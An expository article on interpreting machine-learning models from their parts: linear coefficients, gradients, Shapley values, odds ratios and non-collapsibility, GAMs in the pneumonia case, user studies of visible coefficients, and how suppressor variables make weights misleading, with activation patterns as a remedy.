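# Interpreting linear models and neural networks from their own parts: coefficients, gradients and activations

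## Background on linear models, neural networks and what an explanation is for

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers so that the formula's outputs come close to the known answers in past examples. People then apply the formula to new cases, for example to judge whether a borrower will repay or whether a photograph shows a dog. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand these formulas and their outputs. Some of its methods require only feeding in inputs and recording outputs. Others use parts that only one class of model has. A linear model has coefficients, which fit on a page if there are few of them. A neural network has gradients and internal activations, which a computer can record while it runs the network.

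### A linear model

A linear model takes the measured properties of a case, its features, multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results to a constant:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The weights, or coefficients, are w₁ to wₚ, and b is the bias, or intercept. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a loan rule with two features. The score is salary plus five times the bank balance, minus $225,000, and the bank lends if the score is positive. The weights are 1 and 5, and the bias is −225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −25,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

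Linear models make the strong assumption that a given change in a feature moves the output in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the feature's starting value. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives cases where this fails. A rise in income from nothing to 50,000 probably increases the chance of repayment more than a rise from 1 million to 1.05 million. With body temperature, even the direction of the effect changes, since the risk of death grows as temperature moves away from 37°C either way. A modeller can fix these two cases by hand, using the logarithm of income or the distance from 37°C as the feature. Nobody knows a similar fix for photographs, because whether a bright pixel suggests a cat or a dog depends on the pixels around it.

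### A small neural network

A neural network puts one or more hidden layers between the inputs and the output. Each unit in a hidden layer, or neuron, computes a weighted sum just as a linear model does and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The most popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The value that results is the neuron's activation. Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

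h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)
s_A = 2h₁ + h₂
s_B = 3h₂ + 1

For the input (2, 1), the sums inside the brackets are 1 and −1, so the activations are 1 and 0, and the class scores are s_A = 2 and s_B = 1. These raw scores are called logits. They can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, class A gets 0.73 and class B gets 0.27.

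Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to both scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. *Softmax Regression*, from the same textbook, explains that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or the "log-odds", which is where the word "logit" comes from. The probability of A can therefore rise because A's logit went up or because B's went down.

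Without the ReLU, the two layers collapse into one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, and s_A becomes the ordinary linear model 3x₁ − x₂ − 4. With the ReLU, the graph of s_A consists of flat pieces joined along folds. Each hidden neuron adds one fold, at the line where that neuron switches on. Strang counts such pieces in *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*. Two inputs and two hidden neurons allow up to four pieces. Strang's own example, with three inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, has 20 adjustable numbers and up to 15 pieces.

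### The gradient, and what it has to do with weights

The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, raising x₁ by a small amount d changes the output by w₁d, whatever the values of the other features. The gradient is therefore the weight vector (w₁, …, wₚ), and it is the same for every input. In the loan rule, it is (1, 5) for every applicant.

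In the network, the slopes depend on the input. A ReLU has slope 1 when its neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so only the neurons that are on contribute to the slopes.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Logit s_A | Gradient of s_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | (3, −1) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

At (2, 1) only h₁ is on. Its slopes are (1, −1), and s_A multiplies them by 2, so the gradient is (2, −2). At (4, 1) the other neuron is also on and adds slopes of (1, 1). The network is therefore a linear model on each flat piece, and the gradient is that piece's weight vector.

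*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) connects the interpretation of linear models to that of neural networks. It starts with a linear score for an image, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. It then replaces a deep network near one particular image with its best linear approximation, whose weights are the gradient at that image. Gradient maps developed from this approximation.

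### Kinds of method

Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes two approaches to interpretability. A modeller can seek interpretability by design by restricting training to models simple enough to read, such as linear regressions or short decision trees. The other approach, post hoc interpretation, is to train whatever model predicts well and analyse it afterwards.

Post hoc methods are either model-agnostic or model-specific. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs. For example, an analyst might shuffle the values of one feature across the dataset and measure how much the model's error grows. A model-specific method uses the model's parts, for instance by looking for the images to which one neuron responds most. Either kind can be local, concerning a single prediction, or global, concerning the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The gradient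 of a linear model is both local and global because it is the same for every input, while the gradients in the table above are local.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) treats the choice between specific and agnostic methods as partly a question of how much internal access a method requires. A bank's own engineers can print the weights. A refused applicant can't, and neither can an outside auditor who is only able to submit test cases. (Such an auditor could still estimate a slope, by nudging one input and seeing how far the output moves.)

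Molnar warns that the categories leak into each other. Logistic regression, a linear model whose output a further function squeezes into a probability, counts as interpretable by design, yet its users have to convert the coefficients into odds ratios before they can read them, and that is a post hoc step. The more surprising case concerns Shapley values. These come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Applied to a model, they divide a prediction among its features, and people usually class them as model-agnostic. But take a linear model, multiply each weight by the distance between the feature's value and its average,

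wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ),

and the results are already Shapley values. Suppose the average loan applicant earns 60,000 and has 20,000 in the bank. The applicant above then gets 1 × 15,000 = 15,000 for salary and 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 for balance. The sum is 40,000, which is exactly the distance from the average score of −65,000 to the applicant's −25,000. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the general derivation, which takes three lines. Notice that both contributions are positive although the bank said no. They compare the applicant with the average applicant, who would have fared worse, and not with the bank's threshold.

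### Are linear models interpretable?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) doubted that choosing a linear model is enough to make it "interpretable by design". He based this doubt on a distinction between three meanings of transparency.

- **Simulatability**: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction.
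- **Decomposability**: each input, each parameter and each calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model they can prove that training arrives at a unique solution; for deep networks Lipton saw no comparable guarantee.

Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, and Lipton did not dispute it. Simulatability depends mostly on a model's size. The linear classifier that *Softmax Regression* describes, which sorts small pictures of clothing into ten categories, has 7,840 weights and 10 biases. Strang's neural network has only 20 numbers in all, so a person could simulate it with a pencil, which would be impractical for the linear classifier.

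Decomposability depends on the features. To compete with deep networks, linear models often need heavily processed inputs, and a weight is hard to interpret when its input is obscure. Networks tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs, whose meaning is clearer. Lipton pointed out that weights can be fragile even when the features are easy to understand. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A feature unrelated to the target can also have a large weight if it helps cancel noise in another feature (statisticians call it a suppressor variable).

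Lipton's scheme is still in use, though not always with his warnings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, sorts them by the same three senses and counts linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of a weight "directly indicate contribution". This is true of contribution to the model's output, but a reader could easily think it also applies to the relation between vaccination and flu, where it doesn't hold. Lipton granted that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, but knew of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

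### Three questions

People want explanations for different ends. Molnar, in *Goals of Interpretability*, lists improving a model, justifying it and its decisions to others, and discovering something about the subject matter. An engineer hunting a bug, a refused applicant and a biologist may all ask "why?" about the same output and need different facts. *GFGE* (2026), a recent framework for generating explanations, accordingly makes the type of question one of its inputs, with why, why-not, what-if and how-to among the types. For the methods that read coefficients, gradients and activations, three questions matter most:

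- What function does the model compute?
- What is the data, or the world it came from, like?
- What change would alter the output?

The loan rule shows how different the answers can be. The formula gives a dollar of salary a weight of 1 and a dollar in the bank a weight of 5. In the example that Karimi and colleagues give, people save 30 per cent of their salary, a figure that isn't in the formula. An applicant who earns a dollar more will therefore tend to have 30 cents more in the bank, and will score 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 points higher.

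A raise of 10,000 would change the decision. It also brings 3,000 in extra savings, which add 15,000 points to the 10,000 from the salary and close the gap of 25,000. The formula alone implies that the change would take a salary 25,000 higher or a balance 5,000 higher, so reading the required raise off the weight overstates it by a factor of two and a half. Weights can also overstate the benefit of a change. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts higher crop yields at higher altitude, but the higher ground is also colder, and the predicted yield may not improve at all.

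An explanation of a model's function can differ from an explanation of the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index, and computed Shapley values in two ways. If the calculation breaks the statistical links between features, which is the version for which the formula above holds, body mass index gets exactly zero. If it keeps the links, body mass index gets a share of the credit, because knowing it changes what one expects waist circumference and the other features to be. Both results are valid, since the model doesn't use body mass index, but body mass index is correlated with features the model does use among the people surveyed.

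Chen and colleagues then tested which version serves which purpose. For a model of loan default, they ranked each applicant's features and set the top ones to their average values, one after another. Following the ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default far more. They also took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so that they knew the right answer. The ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40. A biologist is not interested in the particular formula, which may include one gene from a correlated group more or less by accident.

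A model can also describe its data accurately and still be dangerous to act on. One well-known model of pneumonia deaths predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients earlier and more aggressively, so fewer of them died. If doctors had used the predictions to decide who could wait, they would have taken away the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

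Sometimes a person can know the function completely and still be unable to change the decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) points out that even with a transparent linear classifier, some refused applicants may have no change they could make to flip the decision. If the weights that count against an applicant are on age or past defaults, the full formula shows why the bank refused the loan but gives the applicant no way to get one.

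## How to read the coefficients of a linear model

Take an invented model of flat prices, in thousands of dollars, with size in square metres and age in years:

price = 20 + 3·size − 1.5·age

The coefficient 3 means that the prediction rises by $3,000 for each extra square metre if age stays the same. Each extra year lowers the prediction by $1,500 if size stays the same. The intercept of 20 is the prediction for a new flat with no floor space. No such flat exists, and the intercept only sets the general level of the predictions.

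The condition that the other features stay the same gets harder to keep in mind as the list of features grows. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used an eight-feature model of Manhattan apartment prices that had a negative weight on the total number of rooms. Apartments with more rooms usually cost more. But this model also counts floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, so the weight compares two apartments that match on all of those and differ by one room. The researchers thought that people who saw the weight might have taken it for a mistake. (Strong correlations between features can also make such weights unstable from one sample to the next.)

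### Contributions to one prediction

Suppose the average flat in the data has 70 square metres and is 30 years old. The model predicts 20 + 210 − 45 = 185 for this flat and 20 + 270 − 15 = 275 for a 10-year-old flat of 90 square metres. We can divide the difference of 90 between the two features with the rule from the loan example, which multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average.

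| Feature | Coefficient | This flat | Average flat | Coefficient × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 90 | 70 | 270 | 3 × 20 = +60 |
| Age | −1.5 | 10 | 30 | −15 | −1.5 × (−20) = +30 |

Age has a negative coefficient. Multiplying that coefficient by the flat's age gives −15, which Molnar's *Methods Overview* calls the feature's effect. Age's contribution relative to the average flat is +30, because this flat is 20 years newer than average.

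The contributions depend on which average the flat is compared with. In a new development where the average flat is 80 square metres and 5 years old, the average prediction is 252.5. Compared with that average, the same flat under the same formula gets +30 for size and −7.5 for age, so its age now counts against it.

### Units and rankings

A coefficient's size depends on the unit of its feature. If the modeller records age in years, its coefficient is −1.5, compared with −15 in decades and −0.125 in months. All three versions make identical predictions. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* describes ranking features by "simply looking at the regression coefficients", which fails when the features have different units. In the flat model, changing age from years to decades moves it ahead of size into first place.

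To compare coefficients whose features have different units, analysts usually multiply each one by its feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. This standardised coefficient is the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one standard deviation. If size has a coefficient of 3 and a standard deviation of 10 square metres, and age has a coefficient of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 25 years, the standardised coefficients are 30 and −37.5. Age ranks first because its standardised coefficient is larger in magnitude, and changing the unit of age would not alter this.

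However, standard deviations come from the data. In a district where builders put up all the flats within a few years of each other, the standard deviation of age might be 4, and the same formula would give age a standardised coefficient of −6. The standardised coefficient therefore depends on the spread of the data as well as on the model.

Standardising also makes rare features look unimportant. A yes-or-no feature that is true of half the cases has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one true of 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a rare disease has a coefficient of 2 and a common one has a coefficient of 0.4, their standardised coefficients are about the same, even though having the rare disease changes the prediction five times as much.

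### Logistic regression: odds and probabilities

Logistic regression turns a linear model's weighted sum z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Solving for z gives

z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A one-unit rise in a feature with coefficient w adds w to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by eʷ, the feature's odds ratio. For a coefficient of 0.7, the odds ratio is about 2, so a one-unit rise roughly doubles the odds. The change in probability depends on the starting probability.

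| Starting probability | Odds | Doubled odds | New probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 2/9 | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% | 5 points |

The gradient of the log-odds with respect to a feature is its coefficient w for every input, while the gradient of the probability p is w·p(1 − p). The probability changes fastest at 50%, where its gradient is w/4, and more slowly towards 0% and 100%.

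Doubling the odds is close to doubling the risk only if the risk is small. It raises a 1% risk to 1.98%, but a 50% risk to about 67%, not 100%. Even specialists make mistakes with log-odds. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described a cancer patient for whom the six largest terms of a hospital readmission model add up to 1.54 in log-odds. They wrote that these terms triple the odds of readmission, but the terms multiply the odds by e to the power of 1.54, which is about 4.7.

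### Odds ratios change when groups are pooled

Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 50% in one group of patients and from 50% to 90% in another. The groups are the same size, and half of each, chosen at random, gets the treatment. The odds of recovery go from 1/9 to 1 in the first group and from 1 to 9 in the second, so the odds ratio is 9 in both. When the groups are pooled, 30% of the untreated patients and 70% of the treated patients recover. The odds then go from 3/7 to 7/3, so the odds ratio is 49/9, or about 5.4.

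Confounding can't explain the drop, because the lottery prevents the treated patients from coming disproportionately from one group. An odds ratio can change when groups are pooled even without confounding, a property statisticians call non-collapsibility. The difference in risk doesn't have this property. The treatment adds 40 percentage points in each group and in the pool. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) gives a similar example, a randomised trial with an odds ratio of 3 among men, 3 among women and a different number overall. The overall figure can't be a weighted average of the two, because any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3.

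If we plot each group as a point, with its untreated risk on one axis and its treated risk on the other, groups that share an odds ratio lie on a curve. Pooling two of these groups gives a point on the straight line between them, which is closer than the curve to the diagonal where treatment makes no difference. The pooled odds ratio is therefore closer to 1 than the one the groups share. *Rothman diagrams* (2025), which uses this construction, adds that the shift is small unless the feature that defines the groups strongly affects the outcome and the odds ratio is far from 1.

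A coefficient in a logistic regression can therefore change when the modeller adds or drops a feature unrelated to the one of interest. In the example, the treatment's coefficient is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 if the model includes the group and ln 5.4 ≈ 1.7 if it doesn't. In an ordinary linear regression, dropping a feature uncorrelated with the treatment would not change the treatment's coefficient, except by chance.

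The change can be much larger. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives an example with two equal-sized groups, each with a coefficient of 1. The pooled coefficient is 0.80 when the groups' untreated risks are 27% and 73%, and 0.20 when they are 5% and 95%.

Both figures are correct. The larger one applies to a patient whose group is known, and the smaller one compares treated and untreated people across the whole population. The difference between them is not a sign of bias. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), teachers often tell epidemiology students to look for confounding by adding a feature and seeing whether the estimate changes, but an odds ratio can change even when there is no confounding.

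### Keeping the model short enough to read

Lasso regression shortens a long list of coefficients. Ordinary training picks the weights with the smallest squared error, and the lasso adds a charge for the weights' total size:

minimise ½ · (mean squared error) + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|)

If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, every weight moves towards zero by λ, and any weight smaller than λ in magnitude becomes exactly zero. With λ = 5, weights of 30, −37.5, 4 and −2 become 25, −32.5, 0 and 0. This leaves two features to consider instead of four, but their weights are now smaller in magnitude than those from ordinary regression. A zero weight shows only that the feature reduced the error by too little to outweigh the penalty, so the feature may still be related to the outcome.

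A clinician can add up an integer risk score at the bedside. Suppose a logistic regression has weights of 0.72, 1.35 and −0.66 on three yes-or-no features. Dividing the weights by 0.7 and rounding gives 1, 2 and −1 points, and each point doubles the odds. If a patient with no points has a risk of 10%, one point raises it to 18%, two points to 31% and three points to 47%. Rounding does little harm when the estimates are imprecise. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rounded the weights in their models of apartment prices, keeping each within a quarter of a standard error of its estimate.

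Scores lose more when they have to cut a continuous feature into ranges. The credit-scoring company FICO does this with the average age of a person's accounts, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. For data on pneumonia patients, medical experts in the 1990s cut age into ten ranges, the first from 18 to 39 and the fourth from 64 to 68. A model that uses them treats an 18-year-old like a 39-year-old and puts a step between 63 and 64. When Caruana and colleagues trained their own model on the experts' ranges instead of the raw values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.)

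Generalized additive models, or GAMs, avoid cutting. They replace each feature's straight line with a curve:

g(average outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

When the model predicts a probability, g is the log-odds. The contributions still add up, and a reader can inspect one graph per feature, but a single number no longer describes a feature's effect. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, age contributes about −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, so the effect of one more year depends on the patient's age.

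A plain GAM also can't represent interactions between features. In the pneumonia data, cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer can't show. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features and displayed each term as a coloured map. They called this kind of model a GA2M.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
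|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two models, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, were hardly any better or were worse. But in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model scored higher than a GAM, 0.917 to 0.900. Size can be a greater obstacle than accuracy. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their contribution for one patient at a time instead of trying to read the whole model.

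In return, the reader gets exactness. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested how well two popular model-agnostic tools could recover the feature importances of a readable model, which were known exactly. The ranking from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one after 25 samples and 0.87 after 500. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction, stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples and missed about four of the ten strongest features.

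When a model's output is a number, LIME's standard software keeps two copies of the coefficients with opposite signs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports that reading the more obvious copy reverses every explanation. You can catch this error by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with some feature and checking that the feature's coefficient is positive.

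### The pneumonia model

The best-known success of a readable model began with a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned if-then rules from the same kind of data produced the asthma rule mentioned earlier, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

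The researchers assumed the networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as dropping the feature or retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns they needed to remove. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as one negative weight that was easy to find and set to zero. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

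Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with 14,199 of these patients and 46 features. Their GA2M found the asthma pattern again and also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier project had missed. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive care explained these too. The graph for heart rate revealed a quirk in the records. 91% of the patients had a recorded rate of 0, which stood for "normal or not measured", and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

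Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete or redraw one without changing the others. Whether to delete a graph depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, called the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients now get, while a doctor has to decide who gets that care.

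This case is limited evidence for readable models in general. The researchers already knew about asthma when they trained the later model, and they did not test whether practising doctors would spot such faults unprompted. They could only guess why the predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, with possible reasons including retirement and doctors treating the very old differently. They also warned against reading the graphs causally, since adding or removing features and retraining would change the graphs.

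### What people do with visible coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether readable models help ordinary people, in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. The task was to estimate what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. The simpler of the two models was

price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000.

The other kept these numbers and added weights for six more features. The two were almost equally accurate.

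The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. After ten practice apartments, people in these four groups were shown twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

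People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's output best. People who saw all eight coefficients guessed it worst, behind those who saw none. Seeing the coefficients did not make people follow the model more closely, although copying it would have improved their estimates on typical apartments. People who saw the two-feature formula reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who used the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden, but their estimates differed just as much from the model's predictions.

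The researchers invented the last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, to exploit the formula's large weight on bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, but would price it at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overpricing less than people who couldn't. In the final version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the group with the two-feature formula saw a prediction of $1.5 million and gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. A second experiment divided all prices by ten, to bring them near the US median, and its 750 new participants behaved in the same way.

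The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. This suggested that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients but no message again corrected the model less than people who saw neither. Among people who saw the message, the coefficients made no significant difference.

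These results fit with the pneumonia case better than they seem to. The researchers could design the trap because they had read the formula and noticed that it overvalued bathrooms. They remarked that this would have been much harder with a black box. Studying a formula for faults is a different job from pricing one apartment with the formula on the screen. Expertise may not be enough, though. The final version of the paper cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists overtrusted and misused interpretability tools, including one that displayed GAMs.

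More recent experiments have found similarly small benefits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a GAM, and about half of them saw its curves. Of the participants who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 64% did so after seeing the curves and 60% without them, a difference well within chance. The average error was 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without, and this difference was not significant either. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect that small reliably. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much clearer effect, raising the share who relied on it from 51% to 74%. The curves appeared only once, before the task began, so the results may not apply to people who can consult them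 as they work.

More explanation may make a model's faults harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged a model that was unfair by design. The two groups given the most explanatory material had the largest share of people who called the model fair and the smallest share who identified what was wrong.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared linear weights with the if-then rules of a decision tree as simplified stand-ins for a neural network that sorted wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The 340 participants predicted the network's output. On wines, people who had learned the weights were right 72% of the time once the explanation was hidden, compared with 64% for those who had learned the rules. On mushrooms, where the features act less linearly, people with the rules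 did better while the explanation was visible, by 79% to 66%. Cutting the weights from six to three made no significant difference. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension test and did not take part, so the general public would probably do worse.

The participants then had to change one feature so that the network's answer flipped. With a linear model, one division gives the size of the change. Raising the flat's predicted price from 275 to 290, for example, takes (290 − 275)/3 = 5 more square metres. Yet people with the wine weights succeeded in only 44% of attempts, and people with the rules in 27%. This was partly because the explanations, which matched the network's answers on 90% of the examples shown, put the boundary between the two answers in a different place than the network did. A change just large enough to flip the linear model's answer could therefore leave the network's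 unchanged.

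## Why coefficients can mislead about the data

Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to tell from brain recordings which of two tasks a person is doing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the classifier's weights can mislead about which brain regions are involved in the task. A region that isn't involved can have a large weight, and a region that is involved can have a small one. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. More data would not solve the problem, because even the best possible classifier can give a large weight to a sensor that carries no information about the task.

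### Cancelling noise

Suppose one sensor picks up a signal s that depends on the task, plus a stronger disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

| Task | s | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A | 1 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −1 |

The second sensor takes the same values in both tasks, so it cannot separate them by itself. No cut-off on the first sensor separates them either. Subtracting the second sensor from the first, which gives them weights of 1 and −1, separates the tasks perfectly. The second sensor, a suppressor variable, gets as large a weight as the first, although only the first receives the signal.

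*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood marker that reveals a disease. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it needs a weight on sex. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

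The weight describes something real in the data. If the normal level is 10 for women and 14 for men, a reading of 15 is more alarming in a woman. Sex therefore helps predict the disease among patients with the same reading, even though it doesn't among patients in general. A coefficient describes the first relationship, but people easily mistake it for the second.

### An uninformative feature with the larger weight

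In the main example of Haufe and colleagues, the first feature averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. The second averages 0 in both. The noise around these averages is Gaussian and has the same covariance matrix in both classes:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first feature and 0.15 in the second. The covariance of −0.30 means that when noise raises one feature, it tends to lower the other.

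The second feature can therefore help to estimate the noise in the first. The best linear estimate has a slope of −0.30/0.15 = −2, so if x₂ is 0.5, noise has probably lowered x₁ by about 1. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ undoes this, and the best score is x₁ + 2x₂. The general formula for two Gaussian classes with equal covariances gives the same answer. It multiplies the inverse of Σ by the difference between the class averages, which is (3, 0):

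w = (1/0.063) · [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] · (3, 0) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

The direction of the boundary depends only on the ratio of the weights, and the uninformative feature has twice the weight of the informative one. It gets this weight because it reduces the noise variance of the score from 1.02 to 0.42. If the classes are equally common, the error rate falls from about 7% to about 1%.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the ratio of the weights for any such pair of features. The second weight divided by the first is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. The ratio has no upper limit, because s₂ can be arbitrarily small. Its size depends partly on the features' units, as with the age of a flat in years or decades. Multiplying each weight in the example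 by its feature's standard deviation gives 1.81 and 0.77, which puts the informative feature first. But 0.77 is still far from zero, so a reader would count the second feature as relevant to the class.

### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy that turns the model around. The weights describe how to combine the features into an output. The activation pattern describes how strongly each feature varies together with that output f:

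aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f) / Var(f), or for all features at once, a = Σₓw / Var(f)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over all cases, with both classes together. In the example, the gap between the class averages adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the first variance, making it 3.27, and leaves the other entries alone. Multiplying by the weights (1, 2) gives

Σₓw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0).

This is proportional to (1, 0), so the pattern correctly shows that only the first feature differs between the classes. For the two sensors in the earlier table, the same calculation gives (17 − 16, 16 − 16) = (1, 0).

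The formula comes from a theorem that, for every linear model, there is exactly one way to write the features as x = a·f + noise such that the noise is uncorrelated with the output, where a is the activation pattern. An analyst can always compute this pattern, but it shows where the signal is only if the model has extracted the signal well. Suppose a lasso penalty had removed the second feature from the example, leaving weights of (1, 0). The pattern would then be proportional to (3.27, −0.30), and the second feature would have a correlation of −0.43 with the output, because the output would contain noise that the second feature shares. The weight of zero would be a better guide to where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues therefore advised checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

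A feature with a U-shaped relation to the output can also get a pattern value of zero, because covariance measures only linear relations. And if the task activates two brain processes together, the pattern shows both, and you can't tell from it which one the task requires.

In ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is the set of covariances between the features and the target. The weights are the inverse of Σₓ times these covariances, so multiplying the weights by Σₓ gives the covariances back. An analyst could have computed them one feature at a time without training a model. The pattern therefore describes the data but leaves out most of what is specific to the model. It adds more when training includes a penalty, or when there is no known target, as when a program separates a recording into unknown sources.

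To test the method, Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 sensors in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in two corners, and a distractor six times as strong appeared in one of those corners and in a third. They trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets and compared the results with the true pattern of the signal.

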